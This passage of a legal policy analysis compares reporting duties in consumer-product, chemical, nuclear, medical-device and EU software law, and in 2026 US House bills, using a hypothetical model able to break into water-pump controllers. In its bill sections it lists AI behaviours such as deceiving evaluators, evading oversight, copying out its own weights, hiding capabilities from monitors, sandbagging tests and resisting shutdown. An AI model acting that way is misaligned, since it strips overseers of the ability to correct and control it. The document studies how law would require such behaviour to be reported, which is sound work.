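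The other reports could still be useful, because an investigation can rule out a danger, and a report that looks minor may matter when a second company sends a similar one. But weak reports do harm when they delay work on strong ones, and GAO found reasons to worry about that. Under CPSC's manual, staff were supposed to give each new case a provisional danger rating and use it to decide which cases came first, but officials told GAO that they relied on experience instead. Of the 131 cases that ended in corrective action, 78 took more than three months to reach a preliminary finding of a substantial hazard, and six took more than a year.

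The Fast Track program spares staff some of this work, and more than half of recalls in 2023 used it, according to U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2024). An AI regulator could offer a similar program to developers that immediately restrict a capability and warn the people at risk, though the regulator would still have to check that the restriction worked.

A higher or narrower trigger would also reduce the number of reports, but companies exploit narrow triggers. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that, when federal requirements were unclear, denied that their cars had defects or that the defects concerned safety. They also cite a study of state data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the loophole. An AI law that required reports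 only of attacks "without human oversight" would similarly invite companies to argue that an attack was exempt because a tester had pressed a key.

### The incentive not to test

The law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analyzed the other objection, that the duty discourages testing, in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, a company can pay to learn how risky its product is. If the law makes it disclose whatever it learns, buyers get better information from each test, but the company tests less because it can no longer keep bad results to itself.

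An example with invented numbers shows why. A company is selling two gadgets that cost nothing to make. One buyer values a gadget at $100 and another at $60. Either both gadgets are harmless or each will cause its owner $120 worth of injury, with equal probability, and the company is not liable for injuries. Most companies in this market can't afford a test, so buyers assume that a company that reports no result has not done one.

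Without a test, buyers expect $60 of injury on average, so the first buyer will pay $40 and the second nothing. If the company shows that the gadgets are harmless, it can sell both at $60. If it discloses that they are dangerous, it sells neither.

| What the company does | Sales if harmless | Sales if dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Tests and must disclose the result | $120 | $0 | $60 |
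| Tests and may stay silent | $120 | $40 | $80 |

A test therefore adds $20 to average sales when disclosure is mandatory and $40 when it is voluntary. If the test costs $25, the company will run it only under the voluntary rule.

Either rule can be better for society, depending on what the test costs. If it costs $25, the voluntary rule produces an average net benefit of $45, because harmless gadgets reach both buyers, although a dangerous one sometimes reaches the first. Under the mandatory rule, the company doesn't test and the benefit is $40. If the test costs only $10, the company tests under both rules, and the benefit is $70 under the mandatory rule and $60 under the voluntary one, because mandatory disclosure keeps the dangerous gadget off the market. The objection is strongest when testing is expensive and voluntary.

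Polinsky and Shavell also found that the choice of rule makes no difference if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, because the company then bears the cost of a hidden danger itself. An AI developer is unlikely to pay for all the harm, because an attacker may leave no evidence of which model he used, and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

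Two features of AI change the model's conclusions. In the model, the buyers are the people in danger, so bad news reduces sales. In the waterworks example, the people in danger are strangers, and some customers would pay more for an AI system that is good at finding software flaws. A developer therefore has commercial reasons to measure hacking ability even if it must report the result. It has less reason to measure an ability that few lawful customers want, such as helping a novice make a nerve agent.

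Developers test models before release partly to decide whether and how to release them. The developer in the test case made its discovery four months after release, when it gave the model new tools. Testing at that stage is easier to cancel, and a lawyer could advise against it without anyone outside the company noticing.

### How to keep companies testing

If a reporting duty discourages testing, lawmakers can require the tests, as American law already does for children's products, which an outside laboratory must check. A company then can't avoid reporting by choosing not to test. But required tests can still be done badly. CPSC said in January 2026 that it had withdrawn accreditation from four Chinese laboratories for unreliable or falsified reports. An AI developer could also technically comply while giving its model weak tools and only a few attempts at each task. The law would have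 to specify how hard testers must try and when they must test again, for example after the developer gives customers a major new tool.

Imputed knowledge is a cheaper answer, but it does little about a test that nobody ran.

The law can also protect companies that report early. The best-known example is aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and other workers report problems in confidence. NASA runs the system because it doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration can't use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. Wei and Heim say the system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

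NASA also runs an American rail program based on this design, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Protection from punishment is evidently not enough to get companies to take part if they see no benefit in it.

For capability findings, the protection could be limited to the report itself. A regulator might agree not to use a prompt report as evidence that the developer's earlier risk assessment was careless, but remain free to act if the developer then left the danger in place. This would remove part of the reason not to test, though developers could still fear that the regulator will restrict a profitable product, and a regulator that promised never to do so would give up too much. Protection also does little to stop companies from hiding test results, as the US Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of doing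 with a chemical.

### What near misses add

Wei and Heim's nine industries are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Many safety-critical industries collect reports of near misses because these are much more common than injuries. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A regulator that hears only about the worst cases learns slowly, and may learn nothing for years if disasters are rare.

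Reports of near misses would show an AI regulator how people try to misuse a model, whereas a capability test shows only what the model can do when skilled staff try to draw the ability out. If a customer tried to attack a pump controller and was blocked, the regulator would learn that somebody wants to use the ability, how he went about it and which safeguard stopped him. The developer in the test case had to guess how likely an attack was, and ten blocked attempts in a month would provide much better evidence for that estimate.

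Wei and Heim conclude that a single reporting system rarely works well for both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages the candid reports needed for learning. They find general agreement that companies and workers should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. This suggests two channels for AI. Developers would have a legal duty, with penalties, to report serious capability findings, and a separate body without power to fine them would collect reports of near misses. That body should also accept reports from employees, users and outside researchers.

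### A field with a handful of developers

The problem of over-reporting largely disappears when only a few companies have to report. CPSC, which oversees products from toys to treadmills, conducted 1,000 defect investigations over four years, or about 250 a year. If ten frontier developers each filed a report every month, a regulator would receive 120 a year. It could set a low threshold for reporting and still read every report. Each report would take more expertise to assess, though, and the regulator would have to compete with developers to hire people who can judge whether a model threatens a waterworks.

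Confidential reporting is harder when there are few developers. Removing an airline's name from a report hides it among many others, but an expert could probably identify one of five AI developers from a description of its model, and competitors might too. Voluntary reporting is also vulnerable to a single refusal, which could remove a fifth of the field, perhaps the developer with the most to report.

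The most serious difference is that a regulator would have more trouble catching an AI developer that stays silent. CPSC has sources besides company reports. Its hospital system supplies almost 400,000 product-related cases a year, and its staff review about 8,000 death certificates, according to CPSC's *2024 Report to the President and Congress*. Gree and Peloton also had customers who could complain about burning machines and injured children. A capability that nobody has misused produces no patients or complaints. If the developer in the test case deleted its results, the regulator might never learn that it had failed to report.

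A penalty for failing to report deters AI developers less than it deters makers of consumer products, even if the amount is the same, because the failure is less likely to be discovered. Outside testers, protected whistleblowers and inspections can make discovery more likely. Inspection is more practical in AI than in most industries. CPSC could never examine the test records of every appliance maker, but an AI regulator supervising ten developers could visit each one several times a year and compare its test logs with the reports it filed.

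## Laws that are triggered by test results instead of defects

An inspector who finds the waterworks result in a developer's test log can do little about it unless a law required the developer to report it. "Defect" is a poor trigger for that law, because the developer can reply that its model, like a sharp knife, is working properly. Laws in other fields handle this problem differently. American chemical law leaves the word out, while the American nuclear rule keeps it but gives it an unusual meaning. The medical-device rule depends on whether a device has malfunctioned, and the European Union's new cybersecurity law requires a report only after an attack.

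### Chemicals and section 8(e)

Chemicals often harm people through the same property that makes them useful. A solvent that dissolves grease well may also pass easily through skin. PFOA, which DuPont had used since 1951 for its Teflon products, is extremely stable. That stability helps in manufacturing, but it also means that the human body takes years to get rid of the chemical. Such a substance is not defective, so a duty to report defects would not cover the danger.

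Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in effect since January 1, 1977, covers companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals. A company must immediately inform the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. Congress had already used almost the same wording in section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act to require reports of product defects, but section 8(e) does not require a defect. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, a history by former staff, links the duty to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as those of vinyl chloride.

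EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) interprets the duty to report "immediately" as within 30 calendar days, replacing an earlier limit of 15 working days. Whether a risk is substantial depends on how serious and how probable the effect is, and the more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure it takes to trigger the duty. For cancer, birth defects or death, it is enough that the chemical is on the market. EPA also tells companies to ignore the chemical's economic and social benefits, whereas CPSC expects them to weigh a product's usefulness.

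Companies must report evidence, including laboratory results, that a chemical "can produce" cancer or fatal poisoning. Where appropriate, this includes preliminary results from unfinished studies. Companies may look for corroboration of a test-tube result if they need it to support the conclusion, but they may not wait for proof. They must also report serious effects found during research and development, even if they believe that nobody is exposed.

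A duty this broad could produce many reports of well-known hazards, such as those of gasoline and bleach. EPA prevents this mainly by requiring reports only of new information. A company need not report a result that confirms a well-established effect, or information it obtained entirely from scientific journals or the news. But a result confirms an earlier one only if the two match in respects such as dose and severity, so harm at a much lower dose still counts as new. For an AI model, the equivalent of a lower dose might be an attack that needs much less skill or money than before.

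This wording would cover the waterworks finding. Once the engineer's colleagues had repeated her result of March 1, 2027, the developer would have information reasonably supporting the conclusion that its model can break into pump controllers. Such an attack could kill people and the model is in public use, so the developer could not avoid reporting by arguing that an attack is unlikely or that the model is valuable to water companies. The report would be due by March 31 if the first result was already strong enough to trigger the duty.

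The developer's best argument would be that a chemical injures people without anyone deciding to cause harm. When EPA discusses exposure, it mentions production levels, typical uses and disposal, which are all part of ordinary commerce. It doesn't mention deliberate poisoning, so a version for AI would have to mention criminal use, as with the consumer-product duty.

### The audit program of the 1990s

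Fourteen years after section 8(e) took effect, EPA believed that companies still had reportable studies in their files. Some companies had found serious effects but discounted them by weighing them against other evidence. Others complained that the high penalties for late reports discouraged companies from going through their old studies.

EPA responded with a partial amnesty, set out in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up would search its files and pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other late study, up to a total of $1 million. Once a company reached that limit, with 67 human studies or 167 others, reporting more cost it nothing, so it had no financial reason to hold any back.

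At first, companies had to admit a violation for every study they handed over. Under revised terms, they paid the same amounts without admitting or denying any violation (EPA, 2015). By 1996, 123 companies had settled, according to EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*. Several paid the full $1 million, so each must have found at least 67 unreported studies.

EPA had planned a second phase, on chemicals found in soil, water and air. It dropped that phase because its guidance on contamination was changing so much that EPA thought the guidance should apply only to future reports. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if its standard were vague at first and became clear later.

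The program shows that even large, well-advised companies may accumulate unreported test results if they decide for themselves what is serious. It also offers a way to introduce a new reporting duty. Developers will already have results about released models when an AI law takes effect, and letting them settle old findings for a small fixed payment would give them less reason to hide or delete the results.

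### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont took part in the audit program and settled in October 1996, but it still had not sent EPA a 1981 study of pregnant workers and their babies. The company had found that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. EPA had only animal data on this question until March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water near its plant in West Virginia, sent the agency copies of the company's documents.

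The documents also showed that DuPont had known since 1987 that the water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed. In 2004 Bilott sent EPA blood tests from twelve local people, whose levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with an American average of about 5. DuPont then gave EPA forty-one boxes of papers, in which the agency found three unreported 1997 studies of rats that had inhaled related chemicals.

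EPA alleged eight violations by DuPont, seven of them under section 8(e). In *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (2005), Granta Nakayama, EPA's head of enforcement, explained how the agency decided what settlement to accept. Maximum daily penalties for nearly twenty years of not reporting the 1981 study alone would have totaled $183.8 million. DuPont settled all eight counts for $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on research into how related chemicals break down and on safer chemistry lessons in local schools.

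EPA accepted so much less because it might have lost important points in court. If a judge had found that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt the agency's work, the maximum penalty for the 1981 study would have fallen to about $6.1 million under EPA's own policy. If the judge had counted only the last five years, the maximum would have been $16.6 million. DuPont was also ready to argue that the study only confirmed what animal tests had shown.

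AI developers could make much the same argument. If a model was already known to find flaws in ordinary business software, its developer might say that breaking into a pump controller only confirmed this. The exemption for known effects keeps section 8(e) manageable, but it is the easiest part of the law to abuse. An AI law would need to define how different a result must be to count as new.

According to EPA (2005), the settlement was the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law. The previous record under section 8(e) was the $1 million that some companies paid in the audit program. Nakayama reported that companies had sent EPA significantly more information since it filed its first complaint in 2004. The effect on DuPont is less clear, because the company later paid $3.3 million to settle another case about unreported chemical risks (Center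 for Public Integrity).

### What EPA does with the reports

EPA received 25,222 initial notices under section 8(e) between January 1977 and mid-December 2025. In its request for renewed approval, announced in April, the agency expected about 552 submissions a year from 35 companies (EPA 2026). Most submissions come from toxicity tests. A reporting duty based on test results can evidently last for decades, with a fairly small group of large companies doing most of the reporting, as would be the case in AI.

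EPA has found it harder to read the reports. In October 2025 it announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 reports, over five years' worth at the expected rate (EPA 2025). Staff marked 920 of them as high interest. Non-confidential reports had gone onto a public website automatically, so outsiders could read many of them before EPA staff had assessed them. Automatic publication would be dangerous for a report about unrepaired flaws in control software.

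Companies still find the standard unclear. In comments reproduced in EPA's *Response to Comment for TSCA Section 8(e) Information Collection Request (ICR) Renewal*, 3M complained that the guidance was ambiguous and scattered across several documents and asked for binding regulations. EPA planned to publish a consolidated draft for comment in 2026.

### Nuclear parts that depart from their specifications

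Part 21 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules (10 CFR Part 21) requires nuclear operators and their suppliers to report a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a loss of a safety function that greatly reduces the protection of the public. The rule defines a defect largely as a "deviation" from the technical requirements in a purchase document, so a pump can have a defect before anyone switches it on. A condition involving a safety component also counts as a defect if it could contribute to a reactor exceeding a safety limit in its license.

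The company has 60 days after discovering a deviation to evaluate it, and must send an interim report if it needs longer. If the evaluation finds a defect, the company must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of completing it. The commission must receive a first notice within two days of that person being told, and a full written report within 30 days. These deadlines were in force when President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's rules in May 2025.

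A definition based on specifications can be too narrow, as an episode from the rule's first years shows. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the reactor's state and shut off emergency cooling water too soon, but the plant was running at low power and was not damaged. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel, and proposed new instructions for operators. The company had not sent them out by March 28, 1979, when operators of another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island, made much the same mistake and part of the core melted.

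The stuck valve was an ordinary component failure. Dunn's more important discovery was about how people would respond to such a failure. His finding is hard to describe as a departure from a purchase document, so the broader wording about conditions that could contribute to exceeding a safety limit suits it better.

In the waterworks example, whether the finding is a deviation depends on what counts as the specification. Customers ordered a capable model and received one, so there is no deviation from the contract. But the developer's published risk assessment stated that the model could not attack control software. If a law treated that document as part of the specification, the finding would be a deviation, and the developer would have until April 30, 2027, to evaluate it or send an interim report. Under this approach, a developer that made few claims about its model would have few deviations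 to report, so the law would have to require the assessment and prescribe what it covers.

### Medical devices that malfunction without hurting anyone

Under 21 CFR Part 803, American manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions that hurt nobody. They must report a malfunction when information from any source reasonably suggests that it happened and that, if it happened again, the device or a similar one would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but only five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

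In 2003 EndoVascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device maker Guidant, pleaded guilty to ten felonies and paid $92.4 million over a device for repairing weakened arteries. The part that delivered the device sometimes became stuck inside the patient. The company had sold 7,632 devices and told the FDA of 172 malfunctions, but it did not report another 2,628, including some that involved deaths and emergency surgery. More than a third of the devices had malfunctioned, so prompt reports of the harmless cases would have revealed a pattern early.

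The rule requires the company to consider what would happen if the malfunction recurred, so the company does not have to estimate how often it will recur. This suits AI models because even a rare failure is almost certain to recur when millions of people use the model.

However, the device must first have malfunctioned, meaning that it failed to meet its specifications or perform as intended. The model that broke into the pump controller did what its testers asked. The device rule could cover its developer only if the published risk assessment were treated as a specification, as the FDA treats claims in a device's labeling. If the developer had instead promised that the model would refuse such requests, a single failure to refuse in a test would easily fit the rule.

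### Software flaws that attackers have already used

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report severe incidents affecting a product's security and any "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used in a system without its owner's permission. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days after a remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

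The Article 14 duty is less than three months old, but an earlier case shows how it would work. On January 5, 2021, the security company DEVCORE told Microsoft about serious flaws in its Exchange email server. Other security firms warned Microsoft of actual attacks in late January and early February, and Microsoft released fixes on March 2. If Article 14 had applied, Microsoft would have had nothing to report on January 5, however dangerous the flaws were. The 24-hour reporting deadline would have started running only when Microsoft had reliable evidence of the attacks, about three weeks later.

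Article 14 therefore doesn't require anyone to report the finding in the test case. The ability to attack other companies' software isn't a flaw in the model, and the laboratory test wasn't malicious. The maker of the control software would also have no duty to report its unrepaired flaws to the authorities, even after the developer told it about them. If a criminal later used the model against a real pumping station, the software's maker would have the duty to report.

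The EU had a serious reason for this choice, since a government database of unrepaired flaws would attract spies and criminals. During the negotiations, security experts objected that even reports of exploited flaws could reach too many people too early. Once attackers are using a flaw, keeping it secret protects fewer people. A capability finding is somewhat different, because a developer can report that its model can break into pump controllers without describing the flaws it used.

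Manufacturers may report unexploited flaws and near misses voluntarily, but experience in healthcare suggests that this will leave gaps. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) concluded that relying on voluntary reports there had left incidents unreported and produced data that researchers could not compare.

### Which wording fits an intended or unknown ability

| Law | What must exist | Is an event needed? | How likely must harm be? | Is the waterworks finding reportable by analogy? |
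|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 15(b), consumer products | A defect, a broken rule or an unreasonable risk | No | A defect "could create" a substantial hazard; an unreasonable risk depends on likelihood, severity and usefulness | Probably, as an unreasonable risk |
| Section 8(e), chemicals | Information reasonably supporting a conclusion of substantial risk | No | The graver the harm, the less probability matters | Yes, if criminal use counts |
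| Part 21, nuclear | Mainly a departure from technical requirements | No | It "could create" a substantial safety hazard | Only if the risk assessment counts as a specification |
| Part 803, medical devices | A malfunction, if nobody has been hurt | Yes, though not an injury | Death or serious injury would be likely if it recurred | Probably not, unless the risk assessment counts as labeling |
| Article 14, software | An exploited flaw or a severe incident | Yes | No separate test for an exploited flaw | No |

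Section 8(e) has the best wording for an ability that the maker intended, because the duty to report doesn't depend on a defect. A company can't avoid reporting by arguing that its chemical works as designed. Section 15(b) can also cover intended abilities if they pose an unreasonable risk, but that test lets a developer argue that the model's usefulness outweighs the danger. Weighing usefulness against danger makes sense when a regulator is deciding whether to restrict a product. It is much less relevant to whether the regulator should know about the danger, and a developer is badly placed to do it impartially.

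The same wording covers an ability the developer did not know about, because information triggers the duty, regardless of any earlier promise or specification. But it has no effect if the developer never runs the test. EPA does not read section 8(e) as requiring companies to search for information, although negligence or deliberate avoidance is no excuse. Congress dealt with missing information separately, by giving EPA the power to require chemical testing.

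Part 21 is easier to apply than section 8(e) when a finding contradicts something the developer has published. Section 8(e) requires a judgment about whether the risk is substantial, and the developer and regulator may disagree about that for months, but anyone can compare a test result with a sentence in a risk assessment. Such a contradiction could serve as a second trigger alongside section 8(e)'s wording. It would cover the waterworks finding even if the developer sincerely believed that no criminal would use the ability.

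## Bills and proposals that would make AI capabilities reportable

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to report certain AI capabilities, including the ability to help attack industrial systems. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June 2026. Two other House bills introduced that July would also create federal reporting duties for AI companies, but those duties would apply almost entirely to events rather than capabilities.

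### What Moran's bill would make reportable

California's law covers developers that have used a certain amount of computing power. Moran's bill instead gives the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would then designate the models and developers the duty covers. A company that substantially modifies such a model, for example by training it further, could count as a developer too.

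A covered developer would have to report seven kinds of "reportable activity":

| What is reportable | Must something have happened? | Does it cover the test case? |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or get around safeguards | Yes | No, because the model did what its testers asked |
| Theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or a model trying to copy out its own weights | Yes | No |
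| Capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on industrial systems, critical infrastructure or other important software | No | Yes |
| Evidence that a model has shown, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research | Yes | No |
| Capabilities that could materially help someone make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | No | No, because the ability is of another kind |
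| A near miss in which only luck prevented serious harm | Harm must have been reasonably likely | Possibly |
| Any other capability or incident that the Secretary adds by regulation | Depends on the regulation | Depends on the regulation |

The item on cyberattacks matches the test case almost word for word, since it mentions both industrial systems and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The capability only has to be one that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety, so the developer couldn't avoid reporting it by arguing that its model has no defect, that nobody has misused it, or that water companies find the same ability useful.

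The near-miss item might also apply. It lists the absence of "capability or intent on the part of a user" as an example of luck, and the model was public for four months before the developer's staff discovered what it could do. Perhaps no attack happened only because nobody with a motive had tried. But the developer would have to accept that an attack had been reasonably likely, and it would probably dispute that.

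This item excludes any harm that the developer's own safeguards prevented, so Commerce would not hear about blocked attempts to attack a pump controller.

### Whether a capability can "occur"

A developer must report within seven days of when it knows, or reasonably believes, that reportable activity "has occurred". A capability doesn't occur, so a developer could argue that the capability items apply only once somebody has used the capability. The near-miss item gives this argument some support, because it refers to "an incident or harm of a type described" in the earlier items, as if all of them described events.

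Most of the bill's text, however, suggests that a capability alone is enough to require a report. The bill defines reportable activity as anything on its list, and two of the listed items are simply capabilities. A report must describe the "incident, behavior, or capability" and state when the developer discovered the information, which suits a test result. The item on evasion and deception excludes some behavior that testers deliberately provoked, but the capability items contain no such exclusion. The Office of Rep. Moran, in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, also described the bill as covering dangerous capabilities alongside security breaches and safety incidents. Congress could still avoid some litigation by replacing "occurred" with a clearer verb.

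A more serious gap is that the bill could miss models whose dangerous capabilities are unexpected. In deciding which models to designate, Commerce must give particular weight to whether a model has the listed capabilities. Before the engineer ran her test, the developer had published an assessment that its model could not attack control software. If Commerce relied on capability thresholds alone, it might not have designated this model, and the developer would then have no duty to report the finding that should have led to the model's designation. Commerce could prevent this by also designating models above a certain amount of computing power, which the words "or other thresholds" allow.

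The bill may require too much reporting for models that Commerce has designated. Many of them would have a reportable capability from the first day, and the bill doesn't say how much a capability must improve before a new report is required. It provides only for supplemental reports as "additional material information" becomes available. An exemption like EPA's, for results that confirm a known effect, would help, even though it can lead to disputes.

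The bill has no equivalent of CPSC's rules on imputed knowledge. Nor does it require developers to test their models.

### Who would learn of the finding

If the bill were in force and the developer first reasonably believed the finding after repeating the test on March 10, 2027, its report would be due by March 17. Commerce would also have to require faster reports of anything that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. An ability that is already available to the public could well present such a risk.

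After receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk, Commerce would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. It would have 30 days to tell them about any supplemental report. A first report that presented no imminent or ongoing risk would apparently reach them only if the developer later supplemented it.

Through the notices to Congress, more people would know about the danger, but none of these ten people operates a waterworks or could repair the flaws. Commerce could share the report with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, and use it to prevent harm. But the bill doesn't require anyone to warn the plants or the company that makes their software.

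Developers would get much more protection than companies that report to CPSC. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still use the information to respond to a risk to public safety. It is unclear whether this exception would let an agency order the developer to block the reported ability, since such an order would closely resemble regulation.

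A developer that failed to report would risk a penalty of up to $2 million a day with no overall limit, so the total could pass CPSC's current maximum of $17.15 million on the ninth day. Commerce could also inspect records and issue subpoenas, which would help it find test results that no outsider knew to complain about.

### The FRONTIER Act's four triggers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It keeps California's computing threshold and four kinds of critical safety incident, but makes unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. Deception of the developer doesn't require injury either, so only one of the four kinds requires harm.

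The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader discussion draft dated June 2, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), often shortened to GAAIA. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does. The FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours after they learn facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. It keeps California's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers.

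The shorter deadline wouldn't help in the test case because none of the four triggers applies, including those that require an event but not harm. The engineer had permission to use the model, no catastrophe has happened, and the model stayed under its developer's control and deceived nobody.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer than California's law to covering the danger. Its definition of catastrophic risk keeps California's casualty and damage figures but includes help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. Under the Act, unlike California's law, the finding could therefore count as a catastrophic risk even if a human attacker would direct every step.

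But the bill as introduced doesn't require developers to report a catastrophic risk whenever they find one. The Commerce Department must create a confidential channel for such reports, but the only reports developers must send through it are quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. Any other report is voluntary. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) suggests a broader duty, describing the bill as requiring large developers to "report catastrophic risk arising from their models, including internal use".

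The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, before anyone is hurt. This makes it more important that the developer would have no clear duty to disclose the waterworks finding, since the Secretary could act on it.

The bill could also remove some of the protection in state law. Its ban on false statements covers only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate, and only in the report it publishes when it releases or substantially modifies a model. California's ban covers false statements about catastrophic risk more generally. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the FRONTIER Act as preventing states from imposing new duties on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. A state might therefore be unable to add a duty to report capabilities.

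The June draft would also have protected employees who report problems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act leaves out these protections, so the engineer would have less reason to feel safe going to the government herself.

### Outside verifiers and new capabilities

One provision of the FRONTIER Act mentions capabilities that emerge after an assessment, but it puts the duty to report on a licensed "independent verification organization" rather than the developer. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire such an organization to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The organization would report at least every six months.

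Between those reports, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report if it determined, in light of "emergent model capabilities" or other new information, that:

- its earlier finding that the developer was controlling the risks well enough was no longer valid;
- the corrections it had recommended would no longer be enough;
- something the developer had stated in response to an earlier assessment was no longer accurate.

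If the verifier read the engineer's test log on March 15 and decided on March 22 that its earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have to tell the Commerce Department and the developer by March 29. If it decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The verifier would first have to see the log. The bill requires the developer to give it access to records on request, but does not expressly require the developer to volunteer an alarming result. The verifier would also have to weigh the model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risks, because risk control is adequate under the bill if the benefits are greater. It could honestly conclude that the model's value to water companies and other customers outweighs the danger. Its earlier finding would then still be valid, and it might have nothing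 to report.

The item on inaccurate statements doesn't require that weighing, because a verifier would only have to compare the test result with what the developer had told the government after an earlier assessment. In the test case, though, the developer made the false statement in the risk assessment it published at release. The item would not cover that statement unless the developer had repeated it in its response to the verifier's assessment.

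### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is mainly meant to ensure that companies can shut down their AI systems. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

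A covered incident is one of four things:

- an AI system interferes with an instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control by pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

The casualty threshold is lower than California's, and three of the four items don't require any harm. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the developer in the test case made its discovery in a structured test. The finding also doesn't match any of the four items.

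Hiding a capability is on the bill's list, but because of the exclusion, a model that deliberately does badly on the developer's tests before release apparently doesn't count. California's law might treat the same behavior as reportable deception. Tests are where a developer is most likely to notice that a model is hiding something, so the bill leaves out much of the best evidence.

Lieu's bill would also give the government less power to act early than the FRONTIER Act would, because Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a system only after determining that a covered incident had occurred.

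### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills appears to have become law by December 5, 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was introduced with five cosponsors from both parties, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted to add language on containing models. Better containment would reduce escapes, but it wouldn't make a capability found inside a secure laboratory reportable.

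The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Why a near-miss rule still needs an event

The Hugging Face break-in led researchers to call for wider incident reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, notes that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, and independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases.

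These changes would fill a gap, since a model can do serious damage before its developer releases it. They would still not cover the engineer's test, despite the reference to evaluation, because Wei and Heim define even a near miss as an event. The engineer's model broke into a working copy of a pump controller that was not connected to any pumps. The test went as planned and could not have hurt anyone.

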